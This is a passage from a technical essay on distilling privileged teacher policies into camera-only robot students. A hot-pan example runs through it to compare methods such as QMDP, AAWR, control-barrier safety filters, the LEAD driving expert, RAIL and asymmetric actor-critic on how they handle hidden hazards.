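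*Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (2017) connects QMDP to distillation by proving that imitating a fully informed teacher's values with its training method is equivalent to imitating a QMDP policy. In this method, the student controls the robot up to some point, and then the robot takes a random action. The student learns to predict, from its own observation history, the total score the teacher could achieve from there. Because the student can't see the state, its best prediction is the average score over all states consistent with that history, which is the average in step 2.

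If the robot can only grasp directly or fetch the mitt, QMDP fetches the mitt, which it values at 5.00 points, compared with 1.00 for grasping directly. A student that learns the teacher's values would therefore avoid the burns that come from copying the teacher's actions.

With the check available, QMDP's choices are stranger. The table includes a fourth action, waiting for a moment, which costs 0.1 points and reveals nothing. The true cost of waiting assumes that the robot then checks with water, which is still its best choice:

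| Action | Cost if cold | Cost if hot | Cost according to QMDP | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp directly | 0 | 100 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Fetch the mitt | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Check with water | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Without the option to wait, QMDP does select the check, because checking postpones the decision with little loss of reward and QMDP assumes the temperature will be known by the next step whatever it does. Once waiting is available, QMDP selects that instead. Waiting doesn't reveal the pan's temperature, so the same calculation applies at each step and QMDP waits indefinitely. QMDP would also give a test that misses half of all hot pans the same score as a perfect one.

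QMDP can choose to gather information, though some descriptions say it never does. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* uses a well-known problem with two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and states that QMDP would never listen at the doors before opening one. In its version, opening the safe door earns 100 points, opening the tiger's door earns 0, and listening subtracts 1 point. By the paper's own formula, listening scores 99 and opening a door scores 50, so QMDP would listen. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* more precisely calls any reduction in uncertainty under QMDP "merely incidental".

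Sometimes the student gets the information it needs just by doing the task. *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* trained a planner to search for flight paths for a simulated helicopter in a canyon, where examining a candidate position also shows whether it is blocked. The planner found a path after examining 18 positions, compared with 142 for a greedy search. The same paper describes a case where the approach fails, in which a robot must leave a dark room and could turn on a light to see the door. The teacher already knows where the door is and walks straight to it, so the student learns a slow blind search instead of learning to use the light switch. The hot pan is like the dark room, because nothing the robot does while fetching or grasping the pan reveals its temperature in time.

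### Setting a price on exploration in advance

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* addresses this for cases where engineers have demonstrations but no reward function. Its main example is a harsher version of the tiger problem, in which opening the door with the gold earns 10 points, opening the door with the tiger loses 100 and listening loses 1. The teacher always opens the door with the gold. A student that copies the teacher opens a door at random and gets $-45\gamma$ on average, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. If listening always gives the right answer, a student that listens first gets $10\gamma - 1$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the student that copies averages about −43 points and the student that listens gets 8.5.

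The method has three stages:

1. It infers a reward function from the demonstrations, allowing for the fact that the teacher knew something the student doesn't.
2. The designer lists the states in which the student may explore, such as the state after listening, and specifies a probability distribution for how costly they are. The reward in these states is $k\, r_{\max}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and $k$ is at most 1.
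3. Reinforcement learning in a simulator produces a policy that maximises the expected inferred reward, given the student's changing belief about the hidden fact.

The value of $k$ controls how much the student checks. In the tiger experiment, students listened more often and found the gold more often as the average of $k$ approached 1. At exactly 1, they never stopped listening, because listening was as good as finding gold. At low values, they behaved like plain copies of the teacher. In a larger grid world with image observations, students with a suitable prior did about as well as students trained on a hand-written reward. Students without the prior began by choosing a door at random.

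In the pan example, the designer would have to think of the water test and add it to the list before this method could evaluate it. The demonstrations also give little information about how bad a burn is, because a teacher that fetches the mitt for every hot pan would do so whether the penalty for a burn was 2 points or 10,000. If the inferred penalty were below 5 points, grasping directly would appear to score better than checking, and the student would never check. The designer has to fix the scale by choosing the lowest possible reward, which was −100 in the tiger experiment.

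Given those numbers, the method handles rare hazards correctly because it multiplies the harm by its probability. However, the experiments gave the students exact formulas for updating their beliefs, whereas a robot with a camera would have to learn how to update them. An engineer who already knows which check to make, how much effort it takes and how bad the harm is could also program the robot to make that check.

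### Searching three drawers

*Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the informed teacher but changes when the student learns from it. In one task, a mobile robot must find an object in one of three drawers. The teacher is given the correct drawer, while the student has information only about which drawers it has already opened.

DAgger does badly here because it asks the teacher for a label at every step. Before the student has opened anything, the labels point to different drawers in different episodes, and the student wavers between them. Kim and colleagues' first method, CritiQ, starts from a student trained by behaviour cloning and asks for labels only in situations that the teacher's own runs don't contain. One such situation is standing in front of an open, empty drawer, because the teacher never opens an empty one. A separate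 network, trained to tell the student's runs from the teacher's, detects these situations. The student therefore chooses its first drawer on its own and gets new labels only if that drawer is empty.

The second method, ReTRy, trains the student by reinforcement learning and uses the teacher to choose where practice begins:

1. The student starts from a state that the teacher has visited, and learns from the reward it gets.
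2. The teacher then takes over from states that the student has reached, including those after a wrong guess, and completes the task.
3. The states along the teacher's path become additional starting points for the student.

The student can thus practise the end of a search before it is able to carry out a whole one.

In simulation, the robot also had to push a block to the correct one of three places and find an object in one of four rooms. Over 100 episodes per method, ReTRy succeeded almost every time in all three tasks. Reinforcement learning without the teacher's starting points succeeded in 65% of episodes with the block and in none in the other two tasks. CritiQ succeeded in most episodes, but only 78% of those with the drawers. On a real robot, ReTRy found the object in all 12 drawer trials and CritiQ in about two thirds.

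These students did learn to search, but the teacher had demonstrated every action they used. Opening a drawer completes the task if the object is there and gives information if it isn't. A wrong guess about the drawer only wastes time, but a wrong guess about the pan causes a burn. CritiQ would query the teacher after the burn, and the teacher's label would be to fetch the mitt. The labels could never include using the water, because the teacher doesn't use it.

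ReTRy could in principle discover the check, because it learns from reward, but checking increases the reward only if the student also changes what it does next. A student that has learned always to fetch the mitt loses 1.20 points instead of 1.00 if it tries the water and then fetches the mitt anyway. It benefits only once it also learns to grasp directly when the water makes no sound. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) finds a similar difficulty in planners that simulate many possible futures. Gathering information delays the reward and helps only if a particular sequence of actions follows, so the planners explore information-gathering actions too little to detect their value.

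Learning to check is even harder when the hazard is rare. If one pan in a thousand is hot, there is a 37% chance that a student practises on 1,000 pans without meeting a hot one. Until it meets one, checking a pan before grasping it seems to add a step without preventing any harm.

### Learning to look on a real robot

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, trained robots to move their cameras in order to find things. They imitate recorded actions, but give more weight to the actions that worked out well. A critic with privileged information judges which ones did. Training maximises

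$$\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\!\big(A(s,z,a)/\beta\big)\, \log \pi(a \mid z)\big],$$

where $z$ is what the student observes and remembers, and the advantage $A$ is how much better the action $a$ is than the average recorded behaviour in the same state. A smaller $\beta$ makes the weights more uneven. They call the method asymmetric advantage-weighted regression, or AAWR. It can run on a fixed set of recordings and then continue with the robot's own practice.

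In a simulated task that closely resembles checking for hazards, a robot arm with a camera on its wrist had to find an object and pick it up. The teacher used for distillation went straight to the object, whether or not the camera could see it. The distilled student learned to approach the middle of the workspace, which worked in 80% of trials and failed when the object was in a corner outside the camera's view. A policy trained with AAWR, on 100 imperfect demonstrations followed by up to 900,000 steps of practice, reached 100% success by learning to scan the workspace first.

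In four tasks on a real arm, the robot had to find a toy on shelves or in a cabinet, after which a general-purpose vision-language-action model took over and grasped it. During training the critic received the toy's outline in the camera image. Hu and colleagues scored each search out of 100 for bringing the toy into view, approaching it and keeping it in view:

| Task | AAWR | Same method, critic without privileged information | Behaviour cloning | Programmed search of every hiding place |
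|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf, first version | 92.4 | 79.6 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Bookshelf, second version | 81.3 | 62.6 | 47.7 | 96.0 |
| Shelf and cabinet | 78.2 | 52.3 | 28.1 | 52.8 |
| Shelves and cabinet with hidden areas | 73.2 | 33.2 | 31.5 | 78.2 |

The programmed search scored higher in two of the tasks but took about three to seven times as many steps as AAWR. An engineer might reasonably accept the slower program for a hazard check that takes a second.

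The robot did not practise in any of these four tasks. The policies learned only from human demonstrations, about 30 to 150 per task, which already contained searching, and AAWR picked out the better searches. The only clear case of a robot discovering a search that its teacher lacked is the simulated one, where the robot could practise at length.

A calculation for the pan suggests that practice matters even if the demonstrations include the check. Suppose a third of them grasp directly, a third fetch the mitt, and a third check and then respond correctly, with $\beta = 1$. One round of weighting gives the mitt a probability of 55%, the check 45% and the direct grasp almost nothing. Burns are penalized so heavily that the hot pans dominate the weights, and when a pan is hot, a critic with that information rates the mitt 0.2 points above the check. If the robot then collects new data with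 this policy and repeats the step, direct grasps no longer distort the averages, and the probability of the check rises to 63%. Training only on the original recordings could produce a policy that settles on the mitt, which is safe but incurs four times the penalty of checking.

Small data sets are a more serious problem when hazards are rare. If the pan is hot in 5% of cases, 50 demonstrations contain two or three hot pans on average. If it is hot in one case in a thousand, about 95% of such data sets contain no hot pans, so the critic has no burns to learn from and cannot learn that checking is worthwhile. A simulator could supply as many hot pans as needed, but Hu and colleagues trained on real robots because they consider sensors too hard to simulate accurately for this kind of behaviour. A simulated water test would teach the student something useful only if the drop hissed as it does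 on real steel.

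## Limiting the teacher to what the student can perceive

Engineers can also prevent conflicting labels by changing the teacher. They withhold from the teacher any information the student could not infer. Where the student can infer something only roughly, they make the teacher keep a safety margin. The teacher then acts the same way in all situations that look alike to the student, so the student loses nothing by copying it.

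In the pan example, the teacher doesn't receive the temperature, so it takes the same action for hot and cold pans that look identical. Withholding the temperature doesn't determine whether that action is fetching the mitt or grasping the pan directly.

### A safety filter for a robot among people

Seungyeon Yoo, Gawon Lee and colleagues apply both parts of this remedy in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*. Their wheeled robot has one forward-facing colour camera and drives to a goal through a lobby, a library or an outdoor area while a person walks around. A navigation policy proposes each movement, and a safety filter changes that movement only if it would bring the robot too close to something.

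The teacher is itself a safety filter, built on a control barrier function. This is a function $\phi(s)$ of the state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of safety. The filter limits how fast it may fall:

$$\dot\phi(s,a) \ge -\alpha\,\phi(s).$$

Here $\dot\phi$ is the rate at which $\phi$ changes under action $a$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary $\phi$ may fall quickly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A robot that starts out safe and always meets the condition therefore stays safe, provided that $\phi$ reflects the real state. Among the actions that meet the condition for every obstacle $i$, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action:

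$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_a \lVert a - a_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot\phi_i(s,a) \ge -\alpha\,\phi_i(s) \ \text{for all } i.$$

Each constraint is linear in the robot's acceleration and turning rate, so minimising a squared distance under these constraints is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second.

Suppose a robot drives straight toward a person who is standing still, and must stay at least one metre away. If $d$ is the distance between them in metres, then $\phi = d - 1$, and driving at speed $v$ makes $\phi$ fall at rate $v$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the speed limit is $0.5\,(d-1)$, which is 1 metre per second at three metres, 0.5 at two metres and zero at one. If the navigation policy outputs a speed of 0.75 metres per second, the filter allows it at three metres and reduces it to 0.5 at two.

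In the real filter, $\phi$ also depends on how the person and the robot move relative to each other. The simulator stores the person's exact velocity, but Yoo and colleagues deliberately give the teacher less. The student receives the robot's speed, the proposed action and three camera frames, one current and two slightly older. At each step, the teacher does the following:

1. It takes fixed obstacles only from the area in front of the camera, using the nearest surface in each direction.
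2. It counts the person only if they were inside the camera's field of view in at least one of the student's three frames.
3. It estimates the person's velocity at the latest of those frames and assumes that they have kept walking the same way since.
4. It lowers the person's $\phi$ by a margin for errors in that estimate.
5. It solves the quadratic program.

The margin in step 4 is

$$\tilde\phi = \phi - z\,\sigma_\phi,$$

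where $\sigma_\phi$ is the typical error in $\phi$ that results from errors in the velocity, and $z$ sets how cautious the filter is. In the example with the standing person, a deduction of 0.4 would lower the speed limit at two metres from 0.5 to 0.3 metres per second. Yoo and colleagues assume that people change speed more often than direction, so the margin is largest where a change of pace would matter most, as when someone crosses the robot's path. They don't present it as a guarantee that collisions will stay below some probability.

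The student learns by minimising the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Because the teacher rarely intervenes, a student could achieve a low loss by passing on every proposed action unchanged. To counter this, Yoo and colleagues also trained the student's image network to predict whether a person was in view, and had the teacher label many extra actions for each recorded scene, including unsafe ones.

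In simulation, they tested the filters with three navigation policies in the three places, with 100 trials for each combination. The averages were:

| Filter | No collision | Hit a person | Hit a fixed obstacle | Ran out of time | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 21.6% | 25.4% | 4.1% | 48.9% |
| Teacher | 91.5% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 14.7% | 76.8% |
| Teacher without the margin | 87.4% | 12.1% | 0.6% | 12.8% | 74.6% |
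| Student | 86.1% | 10.8% | 3.1% | 12.1% | 74.0% |
| Student of the teacher without the margin | 82.8% | 15.3% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 73.6% |

The student prevented most of the collisions that its teacher prevented, and it copied the teacher's margin. Removing the margin from the teacher raised the rate of collisions with people by 4.8 percentage points for the teacher and 4.5 for the student. With the margin, the robot ran out of time slightly more often but reached its goal about as often as without it.

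SAFER-Splat, an existing filter, received the person's true position during the tests but treats the person as stationary. Robots using it still hit someone in about 20% of trials, nearly twice as often as the camera-only student. Using an imprecise velocity with a margin apparently helped more than using the exact position and ignoring movement, although the two filters also differ in other ways.

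Yoo and colleagues did not train a student on a teacher with complete information, so their experiments don't show how much it helps to hide people outside the three frames from the teacher. The rule for hiding people is based only on the camera's field of view. As described, it would not hide a person who is inside that field but behind a shelf.

They then ran 180 trials with a physical robot, half with the filter and half without. Five people who had not appeared in the training data walked around it. The robot hit someone in 29 of the 90 trials without the filter and in 10 of the 90 with it. Collisions with fixed obstacles fell from 22 to 9, but the number of trials in which the robot ran out of time rose from 2 to 9. Hitting a person in one trial out of nine is far too often for a lobby. The results don't distinguish collisions with people in the camera's view from collisions with people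 outside it, so they don't show how many of the ten a better student could have avoided.

### Hiding unseen pedestrians from a driving expert

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, applied the same idea to simulated cars. Their teacher, which they call the expert, is a hand-written driving program. The original version, PDM-Lite, received the exact positions and velocities of everything nearby. An earlier draft of *LEAD* shows this version stopping for a fire truck that the student's camera couldn't yet see. A student that copies this learns to stop without any visible reason.

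Nguyen and colleagues changed the expert in several ways, which they describe in the paper and in the *Supplementary Material for LEAD*:

- It no longer receives vehicles and pedestrians that the student's sensors can't detect. To check this, the program counts how many pixels of each one appear in the camera image.
- It drives more slowly at night and in rain or fog, at junctions where something blocks the view, and in narrow streets lined with parked cars.
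- It stops for a moving pedestrian as soon as enough of them is visible, without waiting for a forecast of a collision.
- When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats other vehicles as twice as long, wide and high as they are.

These speed reductions total at most 1.75 metres per second, so on a street with a limit of 30 kilometres per hour, the expert still drives at 23.7 kilometres per hour even with the full reduction. That reduction can still make a difference if a child runs out from behind a parked car. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 23.7 kilometres per hour stops in about 7 metres. A car travelling at 30 needs 10 metres, and is still moving at about 22 kilometres per hour after 7.

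The main test was Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about two kilometres each. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of its route and hits one pedestrian scores 40.

Nguyen and colleagues trained the same student network on equal amounts of data from each expert. Its average score rose from 22.51 with the original expert to 34.05 with the restricted one. Both experts scored 73, so the student's improvement did not come from copying a better driver. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark with routes of only about 150 metres, the student's score rose much less, from 83.56 to 84.94.

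The earlier draft breaks the Longest6 v2 result down by type of infraction:

| Student's result | Original expert | Restricted expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians hit per kilometre | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Vehicles hit per kilometre | 1.37 | 0.65 |
| Fixed objects hit per kilometre | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Red lights run per kilometre | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Share of route completed | 70.7% | 62.7% |

The fall in pedestrian collisions is encouraging but rests on very few events. Based on the route lengths, the total over all the test drives fell from roughly eight to three. Under the benchmark's penalty factors, these collisions account for only about 3% of the reduction in penalties, while vehicle collisions account for more than half and red-light violations for most of the rest. So although the higher score is good evidence that the student drives better, it is only weak evidence that the student is safer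 around pedestrians.

It is also unclear which change to the expert helped. The draft attributes the whole improvement to removing road users that the student can't detect. The final paper reports the same two scores but also credits the slower driving and wider margins. The supplement tests the other improvements one at a time but treats these changes as a single step. The published results would look the same if hiding pedestrians from the expert had made the student less careful and slowing down near blocked views had more than made up for it.

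The rules also needed much tuning for driving in this simulator. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the same principles would work for teachers that learn their behaviour.

### Penalising disagreement between teacher and student

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, replace such rules with a penalty. The teacher trains by reinforcement learning alongside its student and loses reward in situations where the student can't reproduce its action. They derive the penalty from a known bound on how much worse than its teacher a student can be:

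$$J(\pi_{\text{teacher}}) - J(\pi_{\text{student}}) \le \frac{2\sqrt{2}\; r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}.$$

$J$ is the expected discounted reward, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step, and $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in the situations the teacher gets into. Distillation normally makes $\epsilon$ small by adjusting the student. Messikommer and colleagues adjust the teacher too, by maximising

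$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t - w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \Vert \pi_{\text{student}})\big)\Big],$$

where $w$ is the weight of the disagreement. The gradient of this expression affects the teacher in two ways. It steers the teacher away from situations where the student would disagree, and it pulls the teacher's action in each situation toward the student's.

The bound motivates the method but guarantees little in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it rules anything out only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00005, whereas the average disagreement between the fully informed teacher and its student is 0.2 for the pan with a 5% base rate.

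To calculate the penalty, the training program needs the student's action at every step, which would normally require rendering a camera image each time. Messikommer and colleagues avoid most of this rendering by adding a network that predicts the student's action from the teacher's inputs. They render images only for a sample of situations, and use this sample to train the student and update the added network.

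Their maze experiment has a hidden hazard much like the hot pan. The agent can take a shortcut through a maze that contains both safe cells and lava cells, and stepping on lava ends the episode. The teacher can tell the two apart, but the student observes only that a cell is occupied. A teacher trained without the penalty walked through the maze, and students that copied it failed. With the penalty, the teacher learned to walk around the outside, and its student reached the goal in every test run.

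In a second task, a simulated drone had to fly past pillars. The teacher knew where the pillars were and could fly in any direction without pointing the camera that way, so an ordinary privileged teacher would have no reason to look where it was going. With the penalty, the teacher learned to turn the camera toward where it was flying. Its student succeeded in 46% of runs, compared with 38% for the same method without the penalty and 8% for DAgger.

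The third task was to open a drawer with a robot arm that could block its own camera's view. The teacher learned to keep the handle visible, and the student's success rate rose from 61% to 88%. Changing the robot's movements helped because the cameras could reveal the pillars and the handle, but no change in movement would let a camera show that a pan is hot.

For the pan, the penalty has a weakness that follows from how it measures disagreement. Suppose again that 5% of pans are hot, a burn costs 100 points and the mitt costs 1. Compare two habits the teacher could adopt:

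- If it uses the temperature, it loses 0.05 points on the task and $0.2w$ for disagreement.
- If it always fetches the mitt, it loses 1 point on the task and nothing for disagreement.

The careful habit therefore scores higher for the teacher only if $w$ is above about 4.8. This threshold would be the same if a burn lost 10,000 points, because the teacher that uses the temperature never burns the gripper. The penalty depends on how often and how strongly the policies disagree, but not on how harmful the student's mistake would be. If only one pan in a thousand is hot, the policies disagree less often and $w$ has to exceed about 126.

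Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, avoid this problem by repeatedly updating the teacher to maximise the reward that its student would earn. In the pan example, the student loses 4.80 points per pan if its teacher uses the temperature and 1.00 if its teacher always fetches the mitt, so this objective favours the second teacher without any weight to tune. Song and colleagues proposed a similar but lighter method that modifies the teacher only once.

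### Training the teacher on shared information

RAIL, the method that Mammadov and colleagues developed, leaves the reward as it is and restricts the teacher's inputs. Engineers don't have to list what the student can infer, because two networks learn it from examples:

1. The teacher practises in the simulator, which saves the teacher's and the student's observations of each moment as a pair.
2. One encoder network turns the teacher's observation into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for the student's. Training makes the two embeddings from the same moment similar and embeddings from different moments dissimilar.
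3. With the encoders fixed, reinforcement learning improves a policy that receives only the teacher's embedding.
4. The three steps repeat. On the robot, the student's encoder takes the place of the teacher's, and the policy stays the same.

For a batch of $N$ pairs, the main part of the loss in step 2 is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^T \cdot z_i^S / \rho)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(z_i^T \cdot z_j^S / \rho)},$$

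plus the same expression with the teacher and student exchanged. $z_i^T$ and $z_i^S$ are the teacher's and student's embeddings of moment $i$, their product measures how similar they are, and $\rho$ is a learned scale. The loss is low when each teacher embedding resembles its own partner more than any other student embedding in the batch. The pan's position helps with this matching because it appears in both observations. The temperature doesn't help, since two pans that look the same have the same student embedding. If the teacher's encoder included it, the teacher's embedding would only move further from its partner.

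The encoders in step 3 need to stay fixed. When Mammadov and colleagues also trained the encoders on the reward, hidden information got back into the teacher's embedding because it helps the teacher get more reward. In Corners, where only the teacher knows which corner is the target, student success fell from 100% to 28%. With fixed encoders, a separate network predicted the target corner from the teacher's embeddings with 25.4% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

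Mammadov and colleagues also compared RAIL with the disagreement penalty of Messikommer and colleagues, after searching for the best weight in each task. The success rates were:

| Task | Teacher with disagreement penalty | Its student | RAIL teacher | RAIL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 93% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| TunnelVision | 95% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| CollectHealth | 93% | 49% | 99% | 98% |

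*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), an earlier paper on the method, argues against any change to the teacher's reward because it can disrupt learning of the task or let the agent exploit the new reward. The table is consistent with that argument. The disagreement penalty made the teachers somewhat worse at their tasks, but their students still performed much worse than they did.

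TunnelVision is the most informative of these tasks for hazards. The student sees only the three cells ahead, but an ordinary teacher isn't limited to that view, so it never needs to turn. The RAIL teacher's embedding leaves out the cells that the student can't observe, but hitting an obstacle there still carries a 1-point penalty and ends the episode. Because of this restriction, the teacher has to turn and look before it moves in order to succeed, and the student can copy this.

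RAIL also has drawbacks. It needs the student's observations throughout the teacher's training, which for camera images brings back much of the rendering that two-stage training was meant to avoid. The encoders can be reused, however. With them frozen, Mammadov and colleagues trained new policies for modified tasks without further student observations, and these performed at least as well as policies trained by reinforcement learning on the student's inputs. Mammadov and colleagues give no formal guarantee that the encoders remove all hidden information. The encoders might also discard a faint clue to a hazard, such as slight discolouration of a pan, if that clue does little to distinguish one moment from another.

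### When hiding a hazard removes the caution

The main objection to withholding information is that the teacher can't react to hazards it doesn't know about. In the conference poster for *LEAD*, the caption under the corrected expert reads "Expert ignores hazard". The original expert stopped for a road user the student couldn't see, while the corrected expert drives on. This change makes the student's training data consistent but also removes the example of stopping.

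Withholding the pan's temperature from the teacher can eliminate the imitation gap, the usual measure of successful distillation, while making the robot slightly less safe. Suppose a hand-written teacher has the rule "fetch the mitt if the pan is hot", and the temperature is removed from its inputs. Unless the engineers add another rule, the teacher grasps every pan with a bare gripper. The student can copy this behavior perfectly, so the imitation gap is zero. If 5% of 10,000 pans are hot, this student burns its gripper on all 500 hot pans, compared with 475 for the student of the fully informed teacher.

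The same can happen with a person behind a robot that is about to reverse. A fully informed teacher waits if someone is there. Yoo and colleagues' filter ignores a person once they are missing from all three frames. Its margin has a fixed basis and disappears with the constraint, rather than shrinking gradually as the last sighting gets older. Yet a person who was in view a moment ago is probably still nearby.

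Defenders of the approach can answer that the teacher should treat missing information as a reason for caution. It should keep a safety margin wherever the student's view is poor and base the size of that margin on how often hazards turn up in such places. Nguyen and colleagues do the first of these by slowing the expert near blocked junctions. The student can copy the slowing because the obstruction appears in its camera image whether or not anyone is behind it.

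This answer works for the person behind the robot if the engineers choose the right precaution. Slowing down helps at a blind corner, but a robot that reverses with a forward-facing camera gets no image of the person at any speed. Driving slowly makes the collision gentler and gives the person more time to move away, but the robot still can't react. The robot should turn round first, so that the camera faces the direction of travel.

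Whether that rule is worthwhile depends on how often someone is behind the robot. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for turning and 100 for hitting someone. In a kitchen where someone is behind it 2% of the time, reversing blindly loses 2 points on average, so the robot should turn. In a locked storeroom where the figure is 0.1%, reversing blindly loses only 0.1 points on average, so the robot shouldn't turn. The student can copy both behaviors as long as it can tell the kitchen from the storeroom.

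A margin based on visibility does not help with the hot pan. The pan is close to the camera, well lit and unobstructed, so the view would score as excellent on every test that Nguyen and colleagues use for poor visibility. Only the base rate can justify using the mitt here.

Engineers could give the teacher a rule to fetch an oven mitt for any pan on or near a stove. They would have to think of the hazard in advance, estimate how often it occurs among pans that look alike, and decide how bad a burn is. A pan from the cupboard would need a different rule. This is manageable for one hazard in one kitchen, but difficult for every object that could be hot, electrically live, slippery or occupied by a person.

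Reinforcement learning can find these margins itself if the teacher no longer receives information about the hazard but is still penalized for the harm. A teacher that receives only the pan's appearance loses 100 points whenever a pan turns out to be hot, and learns to fetch the mitt every time. It could even learn to test the pan with water, since the test now lowers its expected loss to 0.25 points. That would require the simulator to model the hiss and both policies to receive the sound, and the teacher would still have to discover the test by trial and error. TunnelVision shows that this can work in a small grid.

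The objection is therefore strongest against teachers that follow written rules, including the safety filter and the driving expert. It also applies to reinforcement learning if engineers remove the hazard from the score as well as the inputs, for example by penalizing only collisions with people the camera could see. If the score left out harm from hot pans, grasping every pan with a bare gripper would score highest. Even with the harm included, a teacher that trains with too few hot pans will learn not to fetch the mitt, which is the best policy in that simulator.

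## Using hidden hazard information to score the student

Engineers can also train the student without a teacher, using reinforcement learning from its own camera images. The simulator uses the pan's temperature to score the student's actions, but the student never receives the temperature as an input, during training or afterwards.

### Penalties for burns the student could not foresee

Suppose again that 5% of identical-looking pans are hot, and that the student loses 100 points for a burn and 1 point for fetching the mitt. If it grasps a hot pan with a bare gripper, the simulator subtracts 100 points, even though the student could not have detected the heat. This would be unfair as a judgement of blame, but it works as training because, over many pans, each bare-gripper grasp loses the student 5 points on average, which is its true expected harm.

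If the student fetches the mitt with probability $m$, its expected cost per pan is

$$5(1-m) + 1 \cdot m = 5 - 4m.$$

The cost falls as $m$ rises to 1, so training favours a student that fetches the mitt every time and loses 1.00 points per pan. Distillation stops at $m = 0.05$, where the cost is 4.80.

Training on most individual pans pushes the student the wrong way. With a cold pan, grasping directly scores 1 point more than fetching the mitt. With a hot pan, fetching the mitt scores 99 points more. Nineteen pans in twenty are cold and make the student more likely to use the bare gripper, but the effect of a hot pan is 99 times as large in the other direction. On average, fetching the mitt scores $0.05 \times 99 - 0.95 \times 1 = 4.00$ points more. Engineers who wanted a distilled student to account for this difference in stakes would have to give hot-pan records a weight of 99 by hand,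 whereas here the weight comes directly from the score.

A student that learns from reward can also learn precautions that its teacher would never show it. In the choice between a hot and a cold pan, the teacher never uses the mitt, but the student can try it, lose 1 point instead of an average of 50, and keep using it.

### Asymmetric actor-critic

Learning from reward is slow when the inputs are images, and much of the difficulty lies in training the critic to estimate future reward from them. But the critic never goes on the robot, so engineers can give it the simulator state instead. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* brought this idea to robot learning in 2017. "Actor" is another name for the policy, and the method is asymmetric because the two networks receive different inputs. It works as follows:

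1. The simulator renders a camera image $o$ of the current state $s$.
2. The actor $\pi$ chooses an action $a$ from the image alone, with some random noise added so that it tries new things.
3. The simulator carries out the action and stores the reward $r$, the action, and the state and image before and after it.
4. The critic $Q$ trains on the stored states. It moves its prediction $Q(s, a)$ toward $r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(o'))$, the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the actor's next choice.
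5. The actor trains on the stored images. Its parameters change so that $Q(s, \pi(o))$ rises.
6. Engineers discard the critic and put the actor on the robot.

In the paper's simplest task, moving a dot to a target, the state contains four numbers and the image contains 30,000. Because the critic receives the state, it doesn't have to learn to interpret images, so it becomes accurate sooner and gives the actor better feedback. Policies trained this way, with randomised textures, lighting and camera positions, picked up and pushed a block with a real arm without any real-world training.

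For the pan, the critic learns a value of −100 for a direct grasp if the pan is hot, 0 if it is cold, and −1 for using the mitt in either case. The actor receives the same image whether the pan is hot or cold, so its updates average these values to −5 for the direct grasp and −1 for the mitt. QMDP also averages values over states that look alike, but it uses the values an agent could achieve if it knew the state from the next step on, whereas this critic estimates what the student itself will achieve. The critic therefore gives no credit for waiting beside the pan, because the student knows no more after the wait.

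The method is still in use. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, freeze a policy trained on real-world data and train a small second policy in simulation to steer it toward its better actions. The critic receives the simulator state, the steering policy receives only what the robot's sensors provide, and there is no distillation. Average success on eight real tasks with a multi-fingered hand rose from 37.8% to 89.9%. The steering policy can make only small corrections beyond what the frozen policy already does. This limit prevents it from exploiting errors in the simulator, but would also prevent it from learning to fetch a mitt if nobody had used one in the real-world data.

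### Why the critic also needs the student's history

A critic that receives only the state can teach the wrong lesson, because it has no access to what the student has found out. Many algorithms judge an action by comparing the critic's estimates before and after it:

$$\hat A = r + \gamma\, V(s') - V(s).$$

The water test lowers the student's score by 0.2 points. If the simulator deletes the drop a moment later, the state after the test is the same as before it. Then $V(s')$ equals $V(s)$, and with $\gamma$ close to one, the estimated advantage of testing is −0.2 for every pan. The result of the test is held only in the student's memory of a hiss or silence, which the critic doesn't receive. If the student currently fetches the mitt almost every time, the estimated advantage of fetching it is close to zero, so training discourages the test.

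The error disappears if the critic receives the student's observation history as well as the state. Suppose the student already responds correctly whenever it tests. For a cold pan, the critic's estimate then rises from about −1 before the test to 0 after the silence, which gives the test an advantage of 0.8. For a hot pan, the estimate stays at −1 and the advantage is −0.2. The average advantage is 0.75, which equals what the test saves compared with always fetching the mitt.

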